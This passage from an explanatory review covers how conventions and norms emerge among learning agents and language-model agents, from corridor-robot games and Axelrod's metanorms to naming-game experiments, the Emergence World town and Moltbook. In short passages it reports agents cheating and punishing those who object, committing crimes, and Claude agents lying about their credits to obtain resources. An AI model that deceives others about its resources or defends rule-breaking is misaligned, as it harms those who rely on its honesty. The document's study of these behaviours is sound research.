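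Coordination was much faster, but no rule of this kind can be very fast in a large group. An agent that starts with the wrong option cannot change until it is randomly picked for a meeting, and some agents wait a long time. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the number of meetings must grow at least in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of agents. By that measure, a group of 1,000 needs about 15 times as many meetings as a group of 100.

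Their simulations came close to this limit, but only if agents forgot old experiences. When agents remembered everything, more than 85 per cent of them agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 trials, each with 100 agents and 800 meetings. This rose to 3,298 trials when agents cleared their memory each time they switched behaviour. Old meetings are a poor guide because the other agents have changed their behaviour since. Too short a memory also hurt, because it gave agents too small a sample of the group. The best results came from remembering roughly the last 200 to 300 meetings in the whole group, including those the agent had no part in.

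More options slowed agreement, but Shoham and Tennenholtz had to offer more than four times as many to halve the number of successful trials. Repeating past behaviour can help agents agree. In the simulations of *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, drivers often converged more reliably on one side of the road when they relied partly on habit.

Later researchers gave agents more flexible ways to learn. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), Sen and Airiau proposed a model in which agents use reinforcement learning and keep meeting different partners. Because its partners change, an agent can't just adapt to one partner's peculiarities and has to learn what works in the group as a whole. According to *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), the scenarios include choosing a side of the road and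 deciding which of two drivers gives way at a junction.

Conventions that agents learn in this way are not always stable or efficient. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* examines agents that must repeat an encounter until they resolve it, so every failure wastes time. Conventions emerged, but their stability and efficiency depended on the agents' payoffs.

### Copying others

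Agents can also copy what they see others do. The robot with eight memories met three left-keepers and five right-keepers, so copying the majority would also have led it to keep right. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that copying the majority in the corridor game always leads to the same choice as learning from payoffs, because a robot can tell from each payoff which side the other robot chose.

They agree because both sides are equally good, but in practice some options are often better than others. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a driverless car turning from a side road into a main road, where several combinations of going and yielding may be acceptable but some are better than others.

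Suppose the left side of the corridor has a smoother floor. If two robots both keep left, each earns 2. If both keep right, each earns 1, and if they choose different sides, both earn 0. When a share *p* of the other robots keeps left, a robot earns 2*p* on average by keeping left and 1 − *p* by keeping right. Keeping left is therefore better if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* is greater than one third.

If 12 of 30 robots keep left, every robot sees more than a third of the others on the left. Robots that choose the best reply to what they see will therefore all end up keeping left. If they copy the majority instead, they will all end up keeping right and earn half as much.

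Copying successful agents avoids this mistake. With 12 robots on the left, left-keepers earn 0.76 per meeting on average and right-keepers 0.59, so robots that copy the higher earners will switch to keeping left.

But even robots that take earnings into account can get stuck on the worse side. If fewer than about a third of them start on the left, left-keepers earn less and switch to the right. Once everyone keeps right, they stay there, because a robot that moves left alone earns 0 instead of 1. When all 30 robots choose their first side by tossing a coin, only about 2 per cent of groups get stuck on the right. When each robot has only a one-in-four chance of starting on the left, about 80 per cent do. Anyone who can influence the robots' first few choices can therefore strongly influence the norm.

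### Mistakes and the long run

As described so far, a group that settles on the right stays there forever. Real agents sometimes make mistakes, for example when a sensor fails, and enough simultaneous mistakes can move a group from one norm to the other.

If all 30 robots normally keep right, about 11 simultaneous errors undo the norm. Even the robots that erred then see 10 of the 29 others on the left, which is just over a third, so left is now the best choice for every robot. Undoing the better norm, keeping left, takes about 21 simultaneous errors, because right becomes the best choice only when fewer than a third of the others remain on the left.

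This difference greatly affects how often each switch happens. If each robot errs independently in 10 per cent of rounds, at least 11 robots err together about once in 11,000 rounds, and at least 21 about once in 170 trillion. In the long run, the group will spend almost all its time on the left, whichever side it starts on.

In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) studied players who choose the best reply to incomplete information about what others did in the past, and who occasionally make mistakes. He proved that if mistakes are very rare, the group typically follows one convention almost all of the time over the long run. He called such a convention stochastically stable. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied finite groups in which successful strategies spread and random changes never stop. They too found that these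 continuing changes drastically reduce the number of equilibria that survive.

The convention that survives is the hardest to upset, not necessarily the best. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) explains that Young's process selects the *risk-dominant* equilibrium in games with two players and two options. In a symmetric game like the corridor, this means the option that earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. That option is left, which earns 1, while right earns 0.5.

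But suppose that a robot on the left also loses 2 in repairs whenever it meets one on the right. Keeping left then earns more than keeping right only if more than 60 per cent of the others keep left. Undoing the norm of keeping right now takes about 19 errors, while undoing the norm of keeping left takes only about 13. In the long run the robots will keep right, even though they would all earn twice as much on the left.

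The long run may also be too long to matter. With an error rate of 1 per cent instead of 10, even 11 simultaneous errors happen only about once in 220 trillion rounds. The economist Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that such switches can take an extremely long time, though they can happen sooner if the group can move from one norm to the other in small steps.

The prediction also depends on what causes the errors. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that, with suitable error rates, any stable convention could be the one that lasts. For example, if the robots erred in 10 per cent of rounds while keeping left but only 1 per cent while keeping right, the two norms in the original example would be about equally hard to upset. Young's result is therefore of limited use for forecasting what a real system will do over a few years, unless someone has measured how often its agents err under each norm.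 (Nor does a switch have to wait for a coincidence if a minority deviates on purpose.)

### Who meets whom

These calculations assume that any robot can meet any other. Suppose instead that the 30 robots stand in a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. All of them keep right until two adjacent robots keep left by mistake. Each of the two now has half of its neighbours keeping left, more than the third it needs, so both continue to keep left. The robots on either side of them also have one neighbour keeping left, so they switch too. Keeping left, the better norm, then spreads around the ring after two errors instead of 11.

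The worse norm cannot spread in this way. If a stretch of robots in a left-keeping ring switches to keeping right by mistake, the robots at its ends still have a neighbour that keeps left. They switch back, and the stretch shrinks until it disappears.

Highly clustered networks, in which an agent's contacts tend to be in contact with one another, can also favour the better norm. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that in work by Pujol and others, groups with such networks converged on an efficient convention.

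Agreement can be slow in sparse networks, however. Kittock and Delgado each found that it takes longer in networks with a larger diameter, which is the number of links between the two agents farthest apart. A ring of 30 agents has a diameter of 15, while a group in which every agent is linked to every other has a diameter of 1.

A ring may also never reach agreement. If both sides of the corridor are equally good, half of the ring can keep left while the other half keeps right. A robot at the border has one neighbour of each kind and gains nothing by switching. Griffiths and Luck, and also Villatoro and colleagues, proposed dissolving such local conventions by letting agents change whom they are linked to. The designer can therefore influence which norm emerges, and how widely agents share it, by deciding who meets whom.

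### Punishment among peers

Conventions like these sustain themselves. But when agents can gain by breaking a norm, the others may have to punish violations, usually at some loss to themselves. Axelrod's 1986 norms game was an early attempt to simulate how such a norm could arise. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) describes the game in detail and tests how robust its results are.

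The game has 20 agents, and each gets one chance to defect per round. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each chance to defect has its own probability *S*, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S* before deciding whether to defect.

Two traits determine an agent's behaviour. It defects if its *boldness* is greater than *S*. When it sees another agent defect, it punishes that agent with a probability equal to its *vengefulness*. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

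After four rounds, the agents produce a new generation. Those that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations alter some of the copies.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He still concluded that boldness would usually end up high and vengefulness low, so the norm against defection would collapse. Everyone benefits when punishment deters defectors, but only the punisher gives up points to carry it out. An agent that punishes five defectors in a round loses 10 points, which is more than its punishment takes from any one of them. Vengeful agents therefore leave fewer copies, and bold agents do well once few others punish them.

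Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. The punisher again loses 2 points and the target 9. Others notice a failure to punish with the same probability, *S*, as the original defection, and the same trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. The norm became established in all five runs. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

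When every agent is fully vengeful, punishment strongly deters defection. A defector gains 3 points and each rival loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. But each of the 19 rivals has a probability *S* of seeing the defection, and any that see it will punish it. The defector therefore loses an average of 19 × 9 × *S* = 171*S* points, while each rival loses an average of 2*S* by punishing. Defecting improves an agent's relative position only if 4 > 169*S*, or *S* is below about 2.4 per cent.

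### Does the metanorm last?

Galan and Izquierdo repeated both experiments with far more computing power, running each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected. With the metanorm, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

The norm fails partly because it deters most defection. Timid agents defect only when they are unlikely to be noticed, and an agent that lets such a defection pass is just as unlikely to be noticed. If each agent's chance of noticing, *S*, is 1 per cent and the other 18 agents are all fully vengeful, the expected penalty for not punishing is 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62 points, while punishing costs 2. Forgiving agents therefore do better, vengefulness falls, and defection becomes safer.

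Vengefulness can also decline by chance. While nobody defects, vengeful and forgiving agents earn the same, so their numbers drift at random. By the time someone does defect, too few agents may be willing to punish the defector. A designer who watched such a group for 100 generations would have seen almost no violations, and could easily have missed that fewer agents were willing to punish them.

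Axelrod's result also depended on details that he had no strong reason to choose. Galan and Izquierdo selected the next generation differently, by repeatedly drawing two agents at random and copying the one with the higher score. The norm then collapsed quickly and was almost certain to be absent in the long run. Lowering the mutation rate tenfold also made the norm collapse sooner.

The size of the penalties also mattered. Under Axelrod's payoffs, an agent can gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the cost and the penalty of meta-punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered these payoffs more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who let the lateness pass.

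More surprisingly, the norm held in almost all runs when they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10. Agents then took slightly greater risks, defecting when *S* was as high as 6.5 per cent. Others noticed more of these defections and more of the failures to punish them, so vengefulness remained an advantage. A norm that agents are often tempted to break may therefore be easier to maintain than one that is rarely tested. But this depends on Axelrod's assumption that one trait governs both kinds of punishment. If agents could obey the norm and leave enforcement to others, Galan and Izquierdo think it unlikely that the norm would last.

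### Language models that punish punishers

Language-model agents can settle on arbitrary conventions, such as a name for an object. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) examined whether agents that could talk to one another would also develop norms about punishment.

One study adapted Axelrod's game for seven agents, all running on GPT-4. Each agent's prompt set its levels of boldness and vengefulness, such as "5 out of 7". The agents first chose whether to take a test honestly, for about 50 points, or to cheat, for about 30 points more. They all then learned who had cheated and discussed the results in turn. A speaker could either name the next speaker or punish someone, which took 20 points from the speaker and 90 from the target.

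Agents punished most often when their prompts gave them high levels of both traits, but the ten runs with such agents differed widely. In two runs, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat, and another cheat retaliated. In two more, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished any agent that punished cheating because they judged that it was disrupting order.

Horiguchi and colleagues regard this as a metanorm, a norm about punishment, that emerged naturally from discussion. It has the opposite effect to Axelrod's metanorm, because agents fared worse for objecting to defection rather than for tolerating it.

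Two runs are weak evidence for any general tendency, especially since the prompts told the agents how bold and vengeful to be. Cheating also didn't lower other agents' scores, so an agent that punished a cheat wasn't protecting anyone's score. Without a comparison group that could punish but not talk, it is hard to tell how much the discussion contributed. The runs do show that agents that can punish may use that power to defend a violation once most of them commit it.

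Horiguchi and colleagues also let the agents evolve over 40 generations. When the agents started with random levels of boldness and vengefulness, both traits settled around the middle of the scale, and punishment rose at first and then subsided. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the two numbers with a description of about ten words, which the language model rephrased each generation. Cheats soon disappeared in two of the five trials but remained common in another. Galan and Izquierdo's findings suggest that 40 generations are too few to tell whether any of these outcomes would last.

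### Why punishment can uphold almost any norm

In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson gave a general reason to expect such outcomes. They argued, as Anagnou and Salge summarise it, that a group can sustain nearly any behaviour by punishing those who depart from it, whatever other effects the behaviour has.

For example, suppose that 20 robots all stop for a while at every junction, even when it is empty. A robot loses 5 points each time it stops, and nobody benefits. If the other 19 robots each fine a robot 1 point for driving on, it loses 19 points instead of 5, so every robot stops. If the robots also fine those that fail to impose fines, each has a reason to keep enforcing the rule. Because everyone obeys, they rarely have to give up any points to enforce it. The same fines could support a useful rule, such as keeping the fire exit clear, because their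 effect doesn't depend on whether the rule does any good.

Which rule a group comes to enforce depends largely on accidents of its history, so similar groups can develop different customs. The argument mainly concerns which norms can persist once most members enforce them. It does not show that a pointless rule is likely to become common. The slow decay of enforcement that Galan and Izquierdo observed could also end a harmful norm as well as a useful one.

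Even when the norm is useful, punishing can do more harm than good. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) in which groups of twelve language-model agents decided how much to give one another. When the agents could spend resources to punish each other, those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

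Competition between groups might eventually weed out harmful norms. Boyd and Richerson have argued that this kind of selection acts on lasting differences between groups. But selection needs many groups and a long time, and a designer may be running only one system. Selection also favours norms that benefit the group, even if they harm outsiders. The pricing algorithms that punished undercutting with price wars had a norm that benefited sellers at their customers' expense.

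## What norms do groups of language models form, and can they be predicted?

Shoham and Tennenholtz did not let their learning rules refer to an option by name, so their agents could not favour left over right. But training can lead language models to treat two options differently even when both bring the same reward, and this affects which conventions groups of them form.

### Agreeing on a name

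Researchers usually study how groups of language models form norms by using the naming game, in which agents try to pick the same name for something without conferring first. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each of the two chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each then learns what the other chose.

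An agent's prompt contains the rules, the results of its last five meetings and its score over those meetings. It doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group, and agents are rewarded only for matching their current partner. The prompt asks the model to predict a player's next move, and the program treats the prediction as that player's move. Agents that chose at random would, on average, match once in ten meetings and lose 35 points per meeting.

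With all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, the whole group ended up using a single letter. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agreed by round 15, with each agent having at least one meeting per round on average. Groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

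A simple mathematical model of the game, whose agents know no language, produces much the same pattern of agreement. But it predicts that the ten letters will win equally often, whereas in the experiment some won far more often than others. The letters that won most often differed from one language model to the next.

Individual preferences explain part of this. The order of the list can't explain it, because the program shuffled the letters for every agent at every meeting. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and their groups always settled on A. The main experiment's ten letters did not include A, but single Llama 3 and 3.1 agents had clear preferences among them. Single Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference, yet their groups favoured certain letters too. Ashery and colleagues call this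 a collective bias, meaning a group settles on one option more often than its members' individual preferences would suggest.

### Where the bias comes from

To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and measured how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to each possible memory. With an empty memory, it chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance.

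In its second meeting, the agent almost always repeats its letter from the first meeting if the two letters matched, and otherwise almost always switches to the letter its partner had used. Averaged over the four possible results of the first meeting, it chooses M 48.7 per cent of the time, which is still statistically indistinguishable from half.

The bias appears at the third meeting. The table shows, for each letter, how often the agent chooses it after its latest partner used it. If the agent treated the letters alike, the two columns would be the same.

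| What the agent remembers | Latest partner used M | Latest partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A failure, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| A match, then a failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The largest difference is in the first row. An agent that has failed twice in this way has tried both letters and met one partner who used each, so its record gives it no reason to prefer either. It still chooses M more than half the time, whichever letter it saw last. If all eight memories are equally common, agents choose M 56.3 per cent of the time at the third meeting, and those with two failures account for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50 per cent.

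The bias then grows, because agents are now more likely to meet a partner that uses M, so M produces more matches, and agents repeat choices that have matched. The eight memories probably understate the effect, because some agents' early partners have already had several meetings and are even more likely to use M.

A developer who asked a fresh copy of the model to choose between Q and M, even 10,000 times, would find no preference. The preference appears only in how the model reacts to particular histories, which arise only when agents interact. It isn't clear why this model reacts to failure differently for M than for Q. Ashery and colleagues found similar biases with other letters, with reworded prompts and in models without fine-tuning (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They also added agents that always used a rival letter, to see how many it takes to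 overturn a convention.

### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", instead of letters, which carry little meaning. The payoffs and the five-meeting memory stayed the same, but each game offered only two words. Each group consisted of copies of one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen QwQ-32B.

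In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. It could amplify a preference. Single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean would suggest. Interaction could also create a preference, as when agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African". Finally, it could reverse a preference. Single agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups settled on "gay" more often. The simple mathematical model can produce only amplification, because its agents' lean stays fixed regardless of what they remember.

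The results also varied between models in ways that were hard to predict from single agents. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences for "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his". Llama groups settled on the same word of a pair in almost every run, whereas GPT-4o groups showed only mild collective effects at this size.

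Flint and colleagues call these departures "collective misalignment", by which they mean only that a group's choice differs from what its members prefer individually. In AI safety, misalignment usually means a departure from human values or intentions, which Flint and colleagues say explicitly they did not measure. They also don't say which word in a pair would be the better outcome. Picking "gay" as a password in a matching game harms nobody. The experiment matters because the same process could affect choices that do have consequences, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

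### Why larger groups become predictable

Running thousands of language-model agents through thousands of meetings would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues replaced the agents with a lookup table. With two words and a memory of up to five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. For each one, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt once and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent then looks up its current memory and draws a word with those probabilities. A model in this game can base its choice only on its memory, so the substitution should make little difference, and the simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves. Quadir, who works for the first author's university, City St George's in London, reports simulations of up to a million agents.

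As group size increased, a larger share of groups settled on the same word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of agreeing groups that settled on "African" rose from 59.9 per cent for groups of three to 72.0 per cent for groups of ten, 98.1 per cent for groups of 100 and virtually 100 per cent for groups of 1,000. Every combination of model and word pair had a size beyond which all groups that agreed chose the same word. Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall" needed only two agents, while Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000.

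This is because chance matters less in a large group. Suppose agents choose their first word by tossing a coin and later favour M by about six percentage points, as in the Llama example above. In a group of 24, the share that starts with M typically differs from 50% by about ten points, so an early lead for Q can easily outweigh that preference, and the group may agree on Q within a few rounds. In a group of 10,000, the typical difference is half a point, so the preference for M decides the outcome almost every time.

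Flint and colleagues also worked out what happens in an infinitely large group, where chance disappears. If *xₖ* is the share of agents with memory *k*, it changes over time according to

d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢxⱼPₖ*(*i*, *j*)

The first term represents agents that lose memory *k* after another meeting. The second represents agents that acquire it, where *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The equation is deterministic, so a group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path.

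The equation also shows that an outcome can be certain even when another is also stable. For some models and word pairs, agreement on the losing word is unstable, so a large group would drift away from it. For others, agreement on either word is stable, and the losing word loses only because groups with empty memories start on the other word's side of the dividing line. A large group that began by agreeing on the losing word might keep it, so predictions for a new group may fail for one with a history.

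Some groups never agree. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large groups keep using both.

### What tests of single agents miss

Testing one agent at a time can mislead developers about how a group will behave. A test of a single Llama agent would give the wrong answer about whether a group would settle on "straight" or "gay". A trial with five agents would also mislead, because the reversal appears only in groups of six or more. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, told Quadir that testing a single group size isn't enough either, and that developers need to try a whole range.

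A large group may be easier to predict than a small one. A developer can predict which word will win with several thousand GPT-4o agents, but only which word is more likely to win with 24. The developer can use lookup tables to find the group size at which this happens with little computation, at least in such a simple game. The table would need about 1.5 trillion entries if agents remembered 20 meetings instead of five, and no finite table could cover agents that talk freely. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents briefly explained their choices. Biases still appeared in groups of neutral agents and still grew with group size, but whether reversals also occur needs more testing.

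All the agents in each of these groups ran on the same model, and any agent could meet any other. Real groups may also differ in both respects. In the previous section, a ring of robots ended up with a different norm from a group in which all the robots could meet, so results for well-mixed groups may not carry over to agents that mostly deal with a few neighbours.

A designer also can't necessarily choose an outcome that is predictable. If every large group ends up with the same word, a designer who wants the other one has to change the model, the options or the starting conditions. Using their multiple-equilibria test, Anagnou and Salge count the winning word as a norm below the critical size but as social scaffolding above it. With GPT-4o, for example, "African" would be a norm among 100 agents, where it wins 98 per cent of the time, but not among several thousand.

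### Who supplies the goal?

Anagnou and Salge have a more serious objection to these experiments. Each agent is prompted to maximise its points, and it earns points for matching. Formal models had already predicted that such payoffs produce conventions. The experiments therefore show that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form on their own. The same applies to studies in which agents decide how much to give each other or contribute to a common pot.

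Experiments with people also set payoffs, but researchers already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. They know far less about what language models act as if they care about. Anagnou and Salge give the example of an agent that buys supplies for a firm. It may be told to "get a good deal", while its training also inclines it to help the seller's agent. Neither aim has a score, so nobody can work out from a payoff table which norms would develop among many such agents.

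The objection applies fully to the finding that groups agree, but much less to the finding about which option they choose. Matching on Q earns exactly as much as matching on M, so the payoffs cannot explain why groups settle on M, and that bias comes from the models. Anagnou and Salge themselves trace the certainty in large groups to preferences that agents acquired in training.

An experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026) suggests that training leaves models with social inclinations that nobody put in the prompt. Models in a simulated meeting voted on a question with no correct answer after hearing others argue for the opposite option. Five of the six models gave in more often when the social stakes were higher, for example when the ballot was open or the others were colleagues they would keep working with. Norms could develop from such inclinations, but the experiment tested how individual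 models respond, not what a group of them would come to enforce.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Simulations in which agents live together for days come closer to the missing test. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations and more than 120 possible actions, including voting, writing blog posts, stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings. Ten agents with roles such as scientist or conflict mediator lived there for up to 15 days. A written constitution prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and the agents could add to it by a 70 per cent vote.

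The researchers, from the company Emergence AI, created five such towns. Four each contained copies of a different model, and the fifth contained a mixture of all four models. According to the company's web account, *Emergence World*, each agent had goals related to its role, but the town as a whole had none. The agents did have to earn energy to survive, so the designers supplied at least one stake here too.

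| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 237 or 352 | 15 |

The first figure for the mixed town comes from Akkil and colleagues' paper, and the second comes from the web account, as do the other crime counts. All the Grok agents died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules, but they did not do what was necessary to survive, and all died within a week.

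Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, with 98 per cent of the votes in favour, and added rules on matters such as taxing inaction and settling wagers. A rule in a constitution is a norm only if it affects what agents do, and Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed these rules. The votes therefore do not establish that the town had strong norms.

The absence of crime in that town may not reflect a group norm either. The designers had imposed the prohibitions, and nobody enforced them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that agents could report crimes at the police station, but reports had no effect and no crime was punished. The Claude agents could still have obeyed the prohibitions out of fear of what other agents might do. To test this, the researchers would have had to remove the agents' ability to affect one another, as Anagnou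 and Salge propose. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, and each model produced the same overall pattern every time. This suggests that the differences between models mostly reflect how each was trained rather than customs that a group happened to develop.

Agents in the Claude town also did wrong in a way that the crime figures don't show. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against records of their credits, the town's currency, and confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents lied about their resources, more than in any other town. The agents typically told others that they had no credits left and asked for some.

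### Does the company agents keep change their conduct?

The mixed town offers better evidence of social influence, because the same models behaved differently there. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions when they lived among themselves, but 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent for Gemini agents and rose from zero to 0.04 per cent for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", in which agents take on the standards of those around them.

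The change in the Grok agents is large, but the mixed town had only three of them, and one committed nine of their ten crimes. They may also have had less to retaliate against, since seven of the town's ten agents rarely committed crimes. That would reduce violence even without a shared standard. Agents running on the same model also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, while the third committed three.

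The evidence about Claude is weaker still. Emergence AI says on its website that peaceful Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when mixed with other models. According to the paper, the two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. This shows that a model with a perfect record among copies of itself can still misbehave among other models, but it is little evidence that the agents learned bad norms from their neighbours.

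The most useful result for prediction is that the towns had already diverged within the first week. A designer could therefore learn more from a short trial of the actual mix of agents than from testing each model alone. But the published figures come from one run per town, and the researchers chose cheaper models rather than each company's best. All the towns also had ten agents, and in the naming game, results from ten agents sometimes poorly predicted what a thousand would do.

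### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote in thousands of communities. It is far larger than any laboratory experiment, and its agents earn no points for matching each other.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *MoltNet*) found signs of norms there in a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They grouped similar posts within each of the 189 communities that had at least 100 posts, then used a language model to classify whether each group followed a clear norm. In 130 of these communities, the model classified at least one group as doing so.

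Feng and colleagues also examined how agents reacted to a flood of messages that used mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on Moltbook. These messages made up 57 per cent of all posts in the data, and 96 per cent on the worst day. In communities that had nothing to do with tokens, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of which complained about it. Agents complained even in communities that the messages had not reached. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), named after the software that many of the agents run on, similarly reports that posts containing risky instructions were more likely to attract replies that tried to enforce a norm.

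Other studies have found little social life. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. More than 91 per cent of post authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Agents could easily have enforced norms by downvoting comments, but only 1,084 comments received any downvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the other agents they interacted with, and that no agent stayed influential for long.

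These findings can be reconciled. Similar posts are a regularity, which is only the first of Anagnou and Salge's three tests. Agents that run on similar models and follow the same instructions may write similar posts without influencing one another. The complaints come closer to enforcement, but there was only about one for every 2,000 token messages, and Feng and colleagues don't show that any agent stopped posting the messages because of them. Anagnou and Salge warn that language models may respond to sanctions with apologies and promises without changing their behavior. Complaints about spam are also common on human forums, so agents could have learned to make them from their training text. On balance, Moltbook shows that agents can express norms without being told to, but not that their groups uphold them.

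Agents may not have written all the posts on Moltbook. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post as an agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Lee and colleagues point out that even when an agent did write a post, the public record doesn't show whether it acted on its own or because its user told it to.

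Much of what the agents did can be traced to the platform's operator. An agent that joins Moltbook downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared them with what agents did afterwards. Limits on how often agents could post, and filters on what they could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice to vote for good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until the operator made it a step in the checklist. The checklist would probably have been more useful for predicting the agents' behaviour than their conversations were.

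## What happens when agents' goals conflict with what the designer wanted?

Moltbook's operator could steer agents by editing a checklist, but only towards aims it had thought to write down. Agents in any system also have goals, which can conflict with other agents' goals, the designer's rules, or an aim the designer never stated.

Suppose sellers' agents set prices in an online marketplace. Two agents selling the same kettle compete for the same buyers, so their goals conflict. If the marketplace bans fake reviews, an agent that could sell more by posting them has a goal that conflicts with the rule. The operator also wants prices to stay low enough that buyers come back. This is an implicit designer goal, meaning something the designer wants from the whole system but has not written into any agent's instructions or rewards. The agents can obey every instruction and still defeat this goal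 by settling on high prices.

A norm that ends one conflict can start another. Competition between sellers keeps prices low, so a norm that ends the conflict between sellers may harm buyers.

### Which laws would self-interested agents keep?

The original theory of social laws assumed that agents would obey them. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asked which laws agents would follow if each acted in its own interest.

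In his model, two agents each choose an action, and a law forbids some of the actions. As before, a law must be useful, which here means that it leaves each agent an action that guarantees it a minimum payoff chosen by the designer, as long as the other agent obeys. A useful law is *stable* if no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do, and all of an agent's permitted actions guarantee it the same payoff.

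These conditions assume cautious agents, which judge an action by its worst possible result. Tennenholtz has in mind contractors that promise to complete a certain number of tasks for a client and earn money only for what they can guarantee.

In one of his examples, two agents each invest in one of four options. The table gives illustrative payoffs for either agent when the other chooses A or B.

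| Agent's choice | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer orders both agents to choose A, each can double its payoff by switching to D. If both must choose B, each gains by switching to C. No other exact instruction works either. But a law that only forbids C and D is stable. An agent that breaks it by choosing C gets nothing if the other chooses A, and one that chooses D gets nothing if the other chooses B. This law is easier to keep because it leaves agents some freedom, so neither can be sure what the other will do.

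The protection depends on the agents being cautious and hard to predict. An agent that chooses by average reward, and expects the other to choose A 60 per cent of the time, will choose D, because D earns 1.2 on average and obeying earns 1. Language models might often be this predictable, since many favour one of two equally good options.

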